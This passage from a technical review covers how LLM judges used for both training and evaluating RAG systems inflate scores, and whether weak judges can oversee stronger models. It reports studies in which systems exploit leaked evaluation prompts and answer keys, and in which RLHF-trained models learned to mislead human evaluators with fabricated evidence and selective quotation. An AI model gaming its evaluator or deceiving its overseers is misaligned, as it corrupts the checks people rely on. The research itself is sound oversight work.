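where $\Delta r_{\text{true}}$ is the change in true quality and $\Delta B'$ is the change in credit that the evaluating judge gives by mistake. If the same judge guided the training, every error the generator has learned to exploit counts as an improvement. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, $\Delta B'$ should be close to zero. The true quality may have risen in either case, so a circular score can exaggerate a real improvement as well as invent one.

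The overlap between training and evaluation can take several forms, none of which requires bad intent:

- The same judge. A team has one judge that works well and uses it for both jobs.
- A related model. Few companies make the strongest models, so the model that writes or labels the training data often comes from the same family as the one that scores the result.
- The same prompts. Developers publish their evaluation prompts, and others reuse them to filter answers because they work.
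- The same criteria. If two teams both define a good answer as complete and fluent, their judges will reward similar answers even if the models and prompts differ.
- A predictable answer key. If an LLM lists the facts that a good answer must contain, another LLM with the same documents can guess much of the list.

### Search systems that contain their own judge

UMBRELA is an LLM judge that grades how relevant a passage is to a question. Its developers ranked 75 search systems entered in the 2024 RAG track of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology, once by UMBRELA's grades and once by human grades. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the developers concluded that UMBRELA could replace the human assessors.

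In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) tested what would happen if the systems themselves used the judge. They reordered every system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, then ranked the systems again by each set of grades. The table shows Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

| Systems compared | As submitted | After reordering with UMBRELA |
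|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

The fairest comparison is between 0.84 and 0.63, because the original 0.89 includes 15 weak systems that are easy to tell from the rest. UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 8% of pairs before the reordering and 18% after it. Among the top 20, agreement was already poor and fell only slightly. The figures for the smallest groups are uncertain because people had graded passages for only 27 questions and five systems form only ten pairs, so a tau of −0.40 means disagreement on seven of them. Reordering by the same grades also makes the systems more alike, which would make them harder for any judge to rank.

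The inflated scores are clearer evidence of circularity. The measure was NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system places the most relevant passages first. After the reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades.

Yet the reordering also improved the systems by human grades. One real entry that used an LLM to reorder the track's baseline results rose from 9th to 4th place with human assessors and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA. Another, built to exploit the automatic evaluation, came 5th with UMBRELA but 28th with human assessors. An LLM judge can therefore be useful within a search system, but its scores then become a poor measure of that system.

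Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA to select the passages it scored highly. Building preference pairs also starts with selecting what a judge scores highly, although UMBRELA grades passages rather than answers, and Clarke and Dietz did not train a model.

### Nuggets as an answer key

One way to limit a judge's freedom is to give it a list of *nuggets*, the key facts a good answer should contain. For the anthrax question, the nuggets might be protective antigen, lethal factor, edema factor and the capsule. An answer that includes three of the four has a *nugget recall* of 0.75. The judge only has to decide whether each fact appears, which is easier than rating the whole answer.

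The method dates from TREC's question-answering track in 2003, as Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Great Nugget Recall*. Human assessors wrote the nuggets, marked as "vital" the ones that a good answer had to include, and then checked each system's answers against the list.

In the fully automatic version of Pradeep and colleagues' evaluation, UMBRELA selects relevant documents, GPT-4o reads them and lists up to 30 nuggets, and an LLM checks the answers against that list. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade, GPT-4o's nuggets included the facts that rulers sold captives to Europeans and exchanged them for firearms. GPT-4o produced a similar list when people selected the documents instead of UMBRELA. A developer who runs a similar prompt on similar documents can therefore probably recover many of the nuggets used for scoring.

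### Crucible with the prompts and the answer key

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a RAG system could gain from knowing parts of its evaluation. They used 19 report requests from TREC's NeuCLIR 2024 track, with ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi and their English translations. Assessors had read the relevant documents in the original languages and written 10 to 20 nuggets per request without LLM help. The judge was AutoArgue, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B. It checks whether each sentence in a report covers a nugget and whether the cited document supports the sentence.

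Their RAG system, Crucible, works similarly. It retrieves documents and has the same Llama model write its own nuggets from them. It then searches the documents for passages that answer each nugget, condenses each passage into one cited sentence, and assembles a report from the highest-confidence sentences. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible guessed one of the assessors' nuggets without seeing the answer key. That nugget asked how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay Dewayne Johnson.

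Dietz and colleagues then gave Crucible two kinds of inside knowledge. Some variants used AutoArgue's own prompts as filters before submitting the report. One filter removed sentences whose citations failed AutoArgue's check, and others removed sentences or source passages that did not cover Crucible's nuggets. Another variant replaced Crucible's nuggets with the assessors' nuggets, to simulate a system that had guessed all of them.

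Crucible's citation filter raised the share of supported citations by 18% to 20% relative to the base version, depending on the report's length. Checking the source passages raised the gain to between 24% and 33%. The coverage filters increased nuggets per sentence by 11% to 140%, but usually lowered nugget recall because they only remove sentences. Giving Crucible the assessors' nuggets raised recall by 44% to 59%. Given both the nuggets and the prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on nugget recall, nuggets per sentence, the share of sentences containing a nugget, and citation support.

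Absolute scores for the short reports appear in a companion paper by Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. All the scores in the table come from AutoArgue.

| System | Nugget recall | Sentences with a nugget | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible, base version | 0.584 | 0.805 | 0.595 |
| Crucible, filtered with AutoArgue's prompts | 0.562 | 0.826 | 0.932 |
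| BulletPoints | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.835 |
| GINGER | 0.230 | 0.219 | 0.450 |
| GPTResearcher | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.571 |

The filter moved Crucible from well below BulletPoints to above it on citation support. This gain is larger than the one in *Insider Knowledge*, where a bug had left out part of Crucible's extraction prompt. Dietz and colleagues inspected the results and think that many of the original citations were correct, but that the filter favours passages where the support is easier to see. They also consider it quite possible that circularity explains the near-perfect score.

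The table also shows Crucible scoring far higher than GINGER, a nugget-based system designed for a different evaluation. *Insider Knowledge* treats this gap as evidence that knowing the evaluation framework helps, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate that effect.

No one systematically re-judged the reports by hand. The team did compare two reports written for the same request, one from the base version and one from a version with inside knowledge, but could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One member found the second report's citations more trustworthy.

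Later entries in TREC 2025 provide some indirect evidence. In a track scored by AutoArgue, the citation filter raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, human assessors gave the team's methods scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the human scores varied much more between methods than AutoArgue's scores did between the filtered versions.

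Leaked prompts and leaked nuggets distort the score in different ways. If the prompts leak, Crucible can select sentences that AutoArgue wrongly accepts, and a careful human reader could catch those errors. If the nuggets leak, AutoArgue's verdicts may all be correct, because the report does contain the required facts, but the score overstates how well Crucible would do on a new request whose nuggets it hasn't been given. People who checked the report against the same leaked nuggets would overstate it too.

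### When a related model supplied the training data

Circularity can also arise through the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that score a "student" model trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 general prompts, then trained a separate copy of the student on each set of answers. The same three models then compared the students' answers on two chat benchmarks.

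If $W_{ab}$ is the share of comparisons that the student of model $a$ wins according to judge $b$, the leakage score for two models is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{aa}-\overline{W}_a}{\overline{W}_a} + \frac{W_{bb}-\overline{W}_b}{\overline{W}_b}\right), \qquad \overline{W}_a = \frac{W_{aa}+W_{ab}}{2}$$

and $\overline{W}_b$ is the corresponding average for the other student. Suppose each judge prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and the other judge's student in 40%. Each student's average is then 50%, and the leakage is 20%.

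With Mistral-7B as the student, leakage averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini. If the effect were symmetric, each judge would have preferred its own student in about 62% of comparisons. Leakage was also high, at 19% to 22%, when the model that wrote the training data had been trained on the judge's answers. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for data from GPT-4o, and to 2.8% for less closely related models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

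Li and colleagues' DPO experiment is the most relevant to this report. They first trained the student on human-written examples, then had it write two answers to each prompt and let GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them. Judges label RAG pairs in a similar way. Leakage was only 5.2%, which in the symmetric case means that a judge preferred the student trained on its own choices in about 53% of comparisons. It was probably low because the student learned from its own text and had less opportunity to copy the judge's style. However, the experiment used only one student model, one pair of judges and two answers per prompt. Choosing from more answers, or repeating the procedure, would give a judge's preferences more influence.

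Style explains part of the leakage. In a later test, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, so a judge can favour a related model without being able to identify it.

The leakage score measures only how far two judges disagree about the two students, so it would be zero if both judges shared the same bias. The leakage scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero, at −0.1% with a Mistral student and 1.7% with a Qwen student, but this does not show that the two judges are fair.

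### How independent the ConsJudge results are

Liu and colleagues compared ways to pick training pairs, including ConsJudge and a rival judge trained on labels from GLM-4-plus. GLM-4-plus also scored two of the six test sets, so any leakage of its preferences should have helped the rival there. There is little sign that it did. With the small MiniCPM generator, the rival came first on MS MARCO by less than 0.2 points, but with the Llama generator it fell behind ConsJudge on both sets that GLM-4-plus scored.

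The overlap in criteria is a more serious concern. Liu and colleagues gave GLM-4-plus the reference answer and had it rate accuracy, informativeness, fluency, logic and harmlessness. ConsJudge is also given the reference answer, and its criteria cover roughly the first four. This overlap could exaggerate its lead over string metrics on these two sets, which averages about 4.8 points with the Llama generator and accounts for most of its overall advantage.

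The other four sets were scored by string matching, so any circularity there favours the generator trained on string metrics, because its training reward included one of the test measures. ConsJudge still scored higher, but only by 0.7 points. Its advantage over the untuned judge is also less likely to come from circularity, since both judges had the same instructions and most of the gap came from the string-scored sets.

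People checked some of the judges' choices but did not rate the trained generators, so the results do not show whether users would prefer a generator trained on ConsJudge's choices. The earlier *RAG-Reward* experiment is stronger here because people judged the trained generator's answers.

### A judge from another family

Developers can score the trained generator with a *held-out judge*, one that played no part in training and preferably comes from another model family. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for generating nuggets automatically, uses this defence by pairing Claude with Llama. If the score rises much more with the training judge than with the held-out one, the generator has probably learned something specific to the training judge.

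*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) supports choosing a judge from another model family. The researchers collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models, then estimated how much extra credit each LLM judge gave its own family's answers compared with equally good answers from others. GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bias was small, but about as large as the gap in score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

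A held-out judge cannot reveal errors it shares with the training judge. The five judges that rejected the same correct answers about former capitals came from different developers, so agreement across model families is weak evidence that a verdict is right. Using a judge from another family also doesn't help if both judges follow the same incomplete rubric. And if developers repeatedly use the held-out judge to decide which version of the generator to keep, they are selecting for its errors too.

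### Secret prompts and criteria

In a *blind evaluation*, developers submit their system to someone else, who runs it on questions and criteria the developers have not seen. Dietz and colleagues recommend this and point to TREC's Auto-Judge track, which distributes their modified versions of Crucible through a blind evaluation platform. Because the evaluation's prompts and nuggets are secret, developers cannot copy them into their system.

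But secrecy cannot stop a system from guessing them. The entry that UMBRELA ranked 5th and people ranked 28th used GPT-4o with an older published prompt, so it did not need UMBRELA's exact wording. Crucible guessed the nugget about Dewayne Johnson without access to the key. Secrecy also does not correct the judge's errors. If a hidden judge favours long answers, a generator trained to write long answers will still benefit from that bias.

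### People and known errors

Having people re-judge a large enough sample can reveal errors that all the LLM judges share. If two generators are equally good, about 70 human comparisons should be enough to detect a judge that prefers one of them 62% of the time, as in the GPT-4o and Gemini experiment. Detecting a preference of 52.6%, the figure implied by the DPO result, takes about 1,400. A typical check of 100 or 200 answers can therefore detect severe circularity but will usually miss mild circularity.

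Developers should also check different kinds of answer separately. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) advises drawing the sample that people check from each relevant group, and reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately. This matters for the lost capitals, which barely changed the overall refusal rate. The survey also recommends keeping at least one measure that needs no judge, such as the string matching Liu and colleagues used.

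Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that people who see an LLM's verdict first tend to approve it, especially under time pressure, so they may not be judging independently. But judging long answers without help is tiring and produces inconsistent ratings. In her prototype, people decide which facts matter, and an LLM only tidies the wording and finds those facts in the answers. This keeps the LLM from choosing the criteria, but it can still make mistakes when matching facts to answers, so people also need to check a sample of the matches.

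A test with known errors can help separate self-preference from a real difference in quality. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) plants contradictions of the source documents in answers and checks whether each judge catches them in its own model's answers and in those of other models. If a judge misses more of them in its own model's answers, those misses are mistakes even if the answers are better written. The test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and a trained generator may have learned to make others.

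## Whether a judge can supervise a model more capable than itself

People can correct a judge only while they can still tell which of two answers is better. If generators outgrow everyone available to check them, developers will have to train them on the verdicts of a weaker judge. RAG looks like a favourable case for this, and the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking an answer against given documents is easier than writing the answer.
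2. The judge stays reliable on the answers that a trained generator produces.
3. Therefore a judge can train a generator that is more capable than the judge.

The judge doesn't need to know more than the generator, because in preference training it only chooses among answers the generator can already write. Yue and Vance found that models learned very little of what their grader knew, even when the grader was much stronger. GopherCite is a precedent, with a reward model 40 times smaller than its generator. But that reward model had learned from human ratings, so GopherCite shows only that a small judge can pass on human judgments to a large generator, not what happens when people can't judge the answers either.

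### Why checking against documents can be easy

A judge with the documents in its prompt looks for a passage that supports each claim in the answer, without having to find the documents or compose anything. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a set of RAG answers with errors marked by people. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its three passages did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gives a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

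Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They used LLM-AggreFact, a test of whether documents support claims, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it by almost 19 percentage points. Judges that had the source still got about a fifth of the claims wrong.

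The checker may not need to be a model that writes text. Kumar and colleagues built one around a small entailment model, which only decides whether one statement follows from another. It found 92.7% of the errors in text based on documents, while an LLM judge given the same source found 91.5%, and it raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, its balanced accuracy fell to 52.2%, close to guessing.

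The team, from a company called Hosho, wrote down 37 predictions before running the experiments and divided them into 83 testable clauses. Of the 81 clauses they tested, 32 met their target and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of their theory's quantitative predictions failed, so they base their advice on the measured effects.

How much a judge gains from having a text to check against depends on what it could work out without one. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. People marked 1,200 answers from six models as right or wrong. Five of those models then judged pairs containing one right and one wrong answer. The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the human marks, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance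 and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Could the judge answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

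The "No" rows give reason for doubt, because a generator more capable than its judge will often answer questions that the judge could not, and a judge with nothing to check against does badly on those. However, the last column shows that giving the judge a correct text closes most of the gap. Krumdick and colleagues note that even the small Qwen judge with a human reference could give better verdicts than GPT-4o without one.

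A retrieved passage helps less than these references do, because the judge has to find the relevant sentence in it and the passage may be wrong. When Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges references with a planted mistake, average agreement on questions that GPT-4o could answer fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with a correct one. Even without planted mistakes, 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

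A model trained as a judge still needs a reference text. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges, three of them trained for the task, on rating single answers without a reference. Their ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good when read alone.

People can check answers outside their own field if they have the right texts. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers without specialised legal knowledge rated answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents, and their ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.88. An LLM judge agreed with the human ratings on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, and nearly all its errors were rejections of answers that people accepted. It rejected about 15% of the correct answers, often for not being specific enough. If such rejections cluster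 in one kind of question, they could teach a generator to refuse questions of that kind.

### Where checking is nearly as hard as writing

Long documents are the most familiar difficulty, though the measured effect varies. Judges on ContextualJudgeBench became less accurate as documents grew longer. Kumar and colleagues found a smaller effect when they hid the true source among ten irrelevant documents, which made the judges miss another 2 to 5% of the errors. They also found that a judge shown only the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. A developer could therefore shorten documents before showing them to a weak judge.

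Shortening works less well for claims that rest on several passages. Suppose an answer states that a second drug trial was larger than the first, and the two trial sizes appear in separate passages. The judge must compare both. If the filter keeps only the passage on the second trial, the judge may reject a correct claim or accept a false one. Checking an answer that rests on a longer chain of reasoning means redoing much of that reasoning.

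Omissions are even harder to check. When an answer makes a claim, the judge knows what to look for, and one supporting passage is enough to verify it. To find out whether an answer left out something essential, the judge has to read everything and decide what matters, much as the generator did. Refusals are hard to check for the same reason, because "the documents do not say" is a claim about all of them. The second-floor example had only three passages, but a judge with fifty would have to search them all before it could accept the refusal.

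Giving the judge a reference answer shows it what a complete answer contains, but can backfire when many different answers are acceptable. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source article for a news summary, a larger share of its complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

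An answer can also mislead even if every sentence is true and supported. If a small trial found that a drug works and a large one found that it doesn't, an answer that reports only the small trial can cite a passage for every claim. A judge that checks the claims one at a time would find no fault with it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites evidence that this matters for human judges too. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, people questioned a single model or person arguing for an answer, and many of their errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

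### Answers trained to convince

The argument for the second premise is that a passage either supports a claim or doesn't, however capable the model that wrote the claim. If answers stay short and cite their sources, the judge's task may not get much harder as generators improve. Consistent with this, people preferred the answers of Zhang and colleagues' trained generator even though it had learned from a reward model, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a strong judge did not give undeserved credit more often as training went on.

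*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence against the idea that a judge can supervise a more capable model. The experiment used QuALITY, a set of questions about texts that average 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two possible answers to each question and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues started with LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on human-written arguments, and trained two versions of it with PPO. One version used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other used a reward model trained on human judgments of arguments about such passages.

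Thirty-five evaluators, experienced readers hired online, then judged answers to 250 questions. They had the passage and three minutes per question, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Measure | General reward, before | General reward, after | Task-specific reward, before | Task-specific reward, after |
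|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8 | 48.2 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7 | 70.2 | 41.0 | 65.1 |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their answers, by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward and 6.0 with the task-specific one, but the answers were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, made up more plausible evidence and picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support them. With both rewards, more than 70% of the evaluators made more errors after the models were trained, so the effect was not due to a few gullible evaluators.

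A control run suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness itself, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

How far this undermines RAG training depends on the time limit. The evaluators had three minutes, but reading 5,000 tokens at ordinary speed takes about a quarter of an hour, so they could check only part of the evidence in front of them. An LLM judge can process the passage in seconds, and Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators with more time or greater ability. But people who supervise a more capable system will often have less time than they need, and so would a weak LLM judge given hundreds of pages. The experiment also used one small model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in newer models.

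In more recent experiments, Kumar and colleagues had a judge criticise a system's output and let the system revise it, without any training. When the judge saw the question but not the source, revision made the answers worse. In another task, the output had to satisfy a list of instructions, and the share it met fell from 84% to 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the list. Telling the system to revise its work, with no critique, gave 87%, and a correct list of its failures gave 90%. Critiques can therefore help, but a critique from a judge that lacks the evidence can be worse than no critique. The decline grew with repeated feedback, which resembles over-optimisation against a reward model.

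### Debate as help for the judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that each debater will expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is typically wrong half the time.

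Many debate experiments give the judge less information than the debaters by hiding the source text. The debaters read a story and quote from it, a program checks that the quotations are genuine, and the judge sees only the arguments and quotations. The judge then depends on the debaters much as a person might depend on a system that knows far more. Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward was based on human judgments from a study with this setup, so it reflected the opinions of people who could not read the story.

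In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and consultant, and four judges ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. On tasks with a passage hidden from the judge, debate also beat answering without help, except for Gemma 7B. But every judge did best when it read the passage, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information best when given it directly.

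Debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone on questions without a passage, where the judge was weaker because it was less capable, not because it lacked the text. Experiments that hide a passage from the judge may therefore overstate how useful debate would be when the judge is less capable.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a generator works. On questions with a hidden passage, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time. The judge found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so a reward based on these verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When the model chose its answer in a debate instead, the judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. Because the model usually chose correctly on the hidden-passage tasks, debate had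 the lower overall accuracy there. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would pick consultancy, even though it is worse at catching the generator's errors.

None of these models learned from the verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters on a judge's verdicts, with a method close to the one used for RAG. The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, and they argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, it had sided with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

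For each turn in a debate, the model wrote alternative speeches for the same side. The reward $r$ for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Ordinary DPO would record only which of two speeches scored higher. Arnesen and colleagues instead turned the difference into a target probability:

$$q = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big)$$

$$\text{loss} = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad m = \beta\,[\Delta(y_1)-\Delta(y_2)]$$

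Here $\Delta$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly a difference in confidence counts. The loss also includes a small term that raises the probability of the better speech. If $\gamma$ were 10, speeches that left the judge 60% and 55% confident would give $q \approx 0.62$, while 90% and 30% would give $q \approx 0.998$. A near tie therefore pulls the model only weakly towards either speech, while ordinary DPO would treat both pairs as equally certain. A RAG developer whose judge is well calibrated could use the same loss to limit the influence of doubtful labels.

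Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although no one had told them which side was right. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants' arguments side by side, one for each answer. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, but the judge still did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

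That last setup is the closest to RAG training, in which a judge compares two answers and neither responds to the other. The important difference is that a RAG judge can usually read the documents. The experiment is also limited evidence that weak judges can supervise stronger models, because the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was far stronger than the 8-billion-parameter debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

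For RAG, debate seems most promising where checking is hard. A second model with the same documents could look for a passage that the answer ignored and quote it to the judge, which could then spot the omission by reading one passage instead of fifty. But the second model could also raise confusing or irrelevant objections that a weak judge might not recognise as such. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 on when debate remains sound despite such obfuscated arguments. It also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in capability.

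### What RAG can show about oversight

RAG is a useful test case because researchers can put the judge at a disadvantage to the generator and still find out whether its verdicts were right. They can shorten or hide the documents the judge sees, or use a smaller judge, and then train a generator on its verdicts. People with the full documents and enough time can then check the generator's answers. In tasks such as long-term planning, perhaps no one has the evidence to do this.

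*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a limit on methods that, like ARES, combine many LLM verdicts with a few trusted human labels. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, these methods still need at least half as many human labels as an evaluation without the judge. The limit may not apply to a RAG judge that checks answers more accurately than the generator writes them.

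Many published results are weaker evidence about oversight than they seem, because the judge is given the answer. ConsJudge chose far fewer correct answers without the reference answer in its prompt. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, all three judges read the reference solution along with each essay. This is sensible for grading an exam, but a supervisor of a more capable model would have no reference solution for the questions that matter most.

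The generators are also small and often weaker than their judges. Zhang and colleagues' small generators learned from o3-mini's preferences, and Zhou and colleagues' judge was twice the size of their generator. These experiments can show how a judge's errors spread, but they test the reverse of the case in the conclusion above. A larger generator might make fewer mistakes for a judge to miss, or it might make subtler ones.

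More capable systems may also choose their own evidence. The standard RAG judge reads documents that a separate retriever found, but research systems such as DR Tulu decide what to search for. Such a system could support every claim with a page it found and never fetch the pages that contradict it. The judge would have to run its own searches to detect this, which would remove much of the advantage that checking an answer has over writing one.
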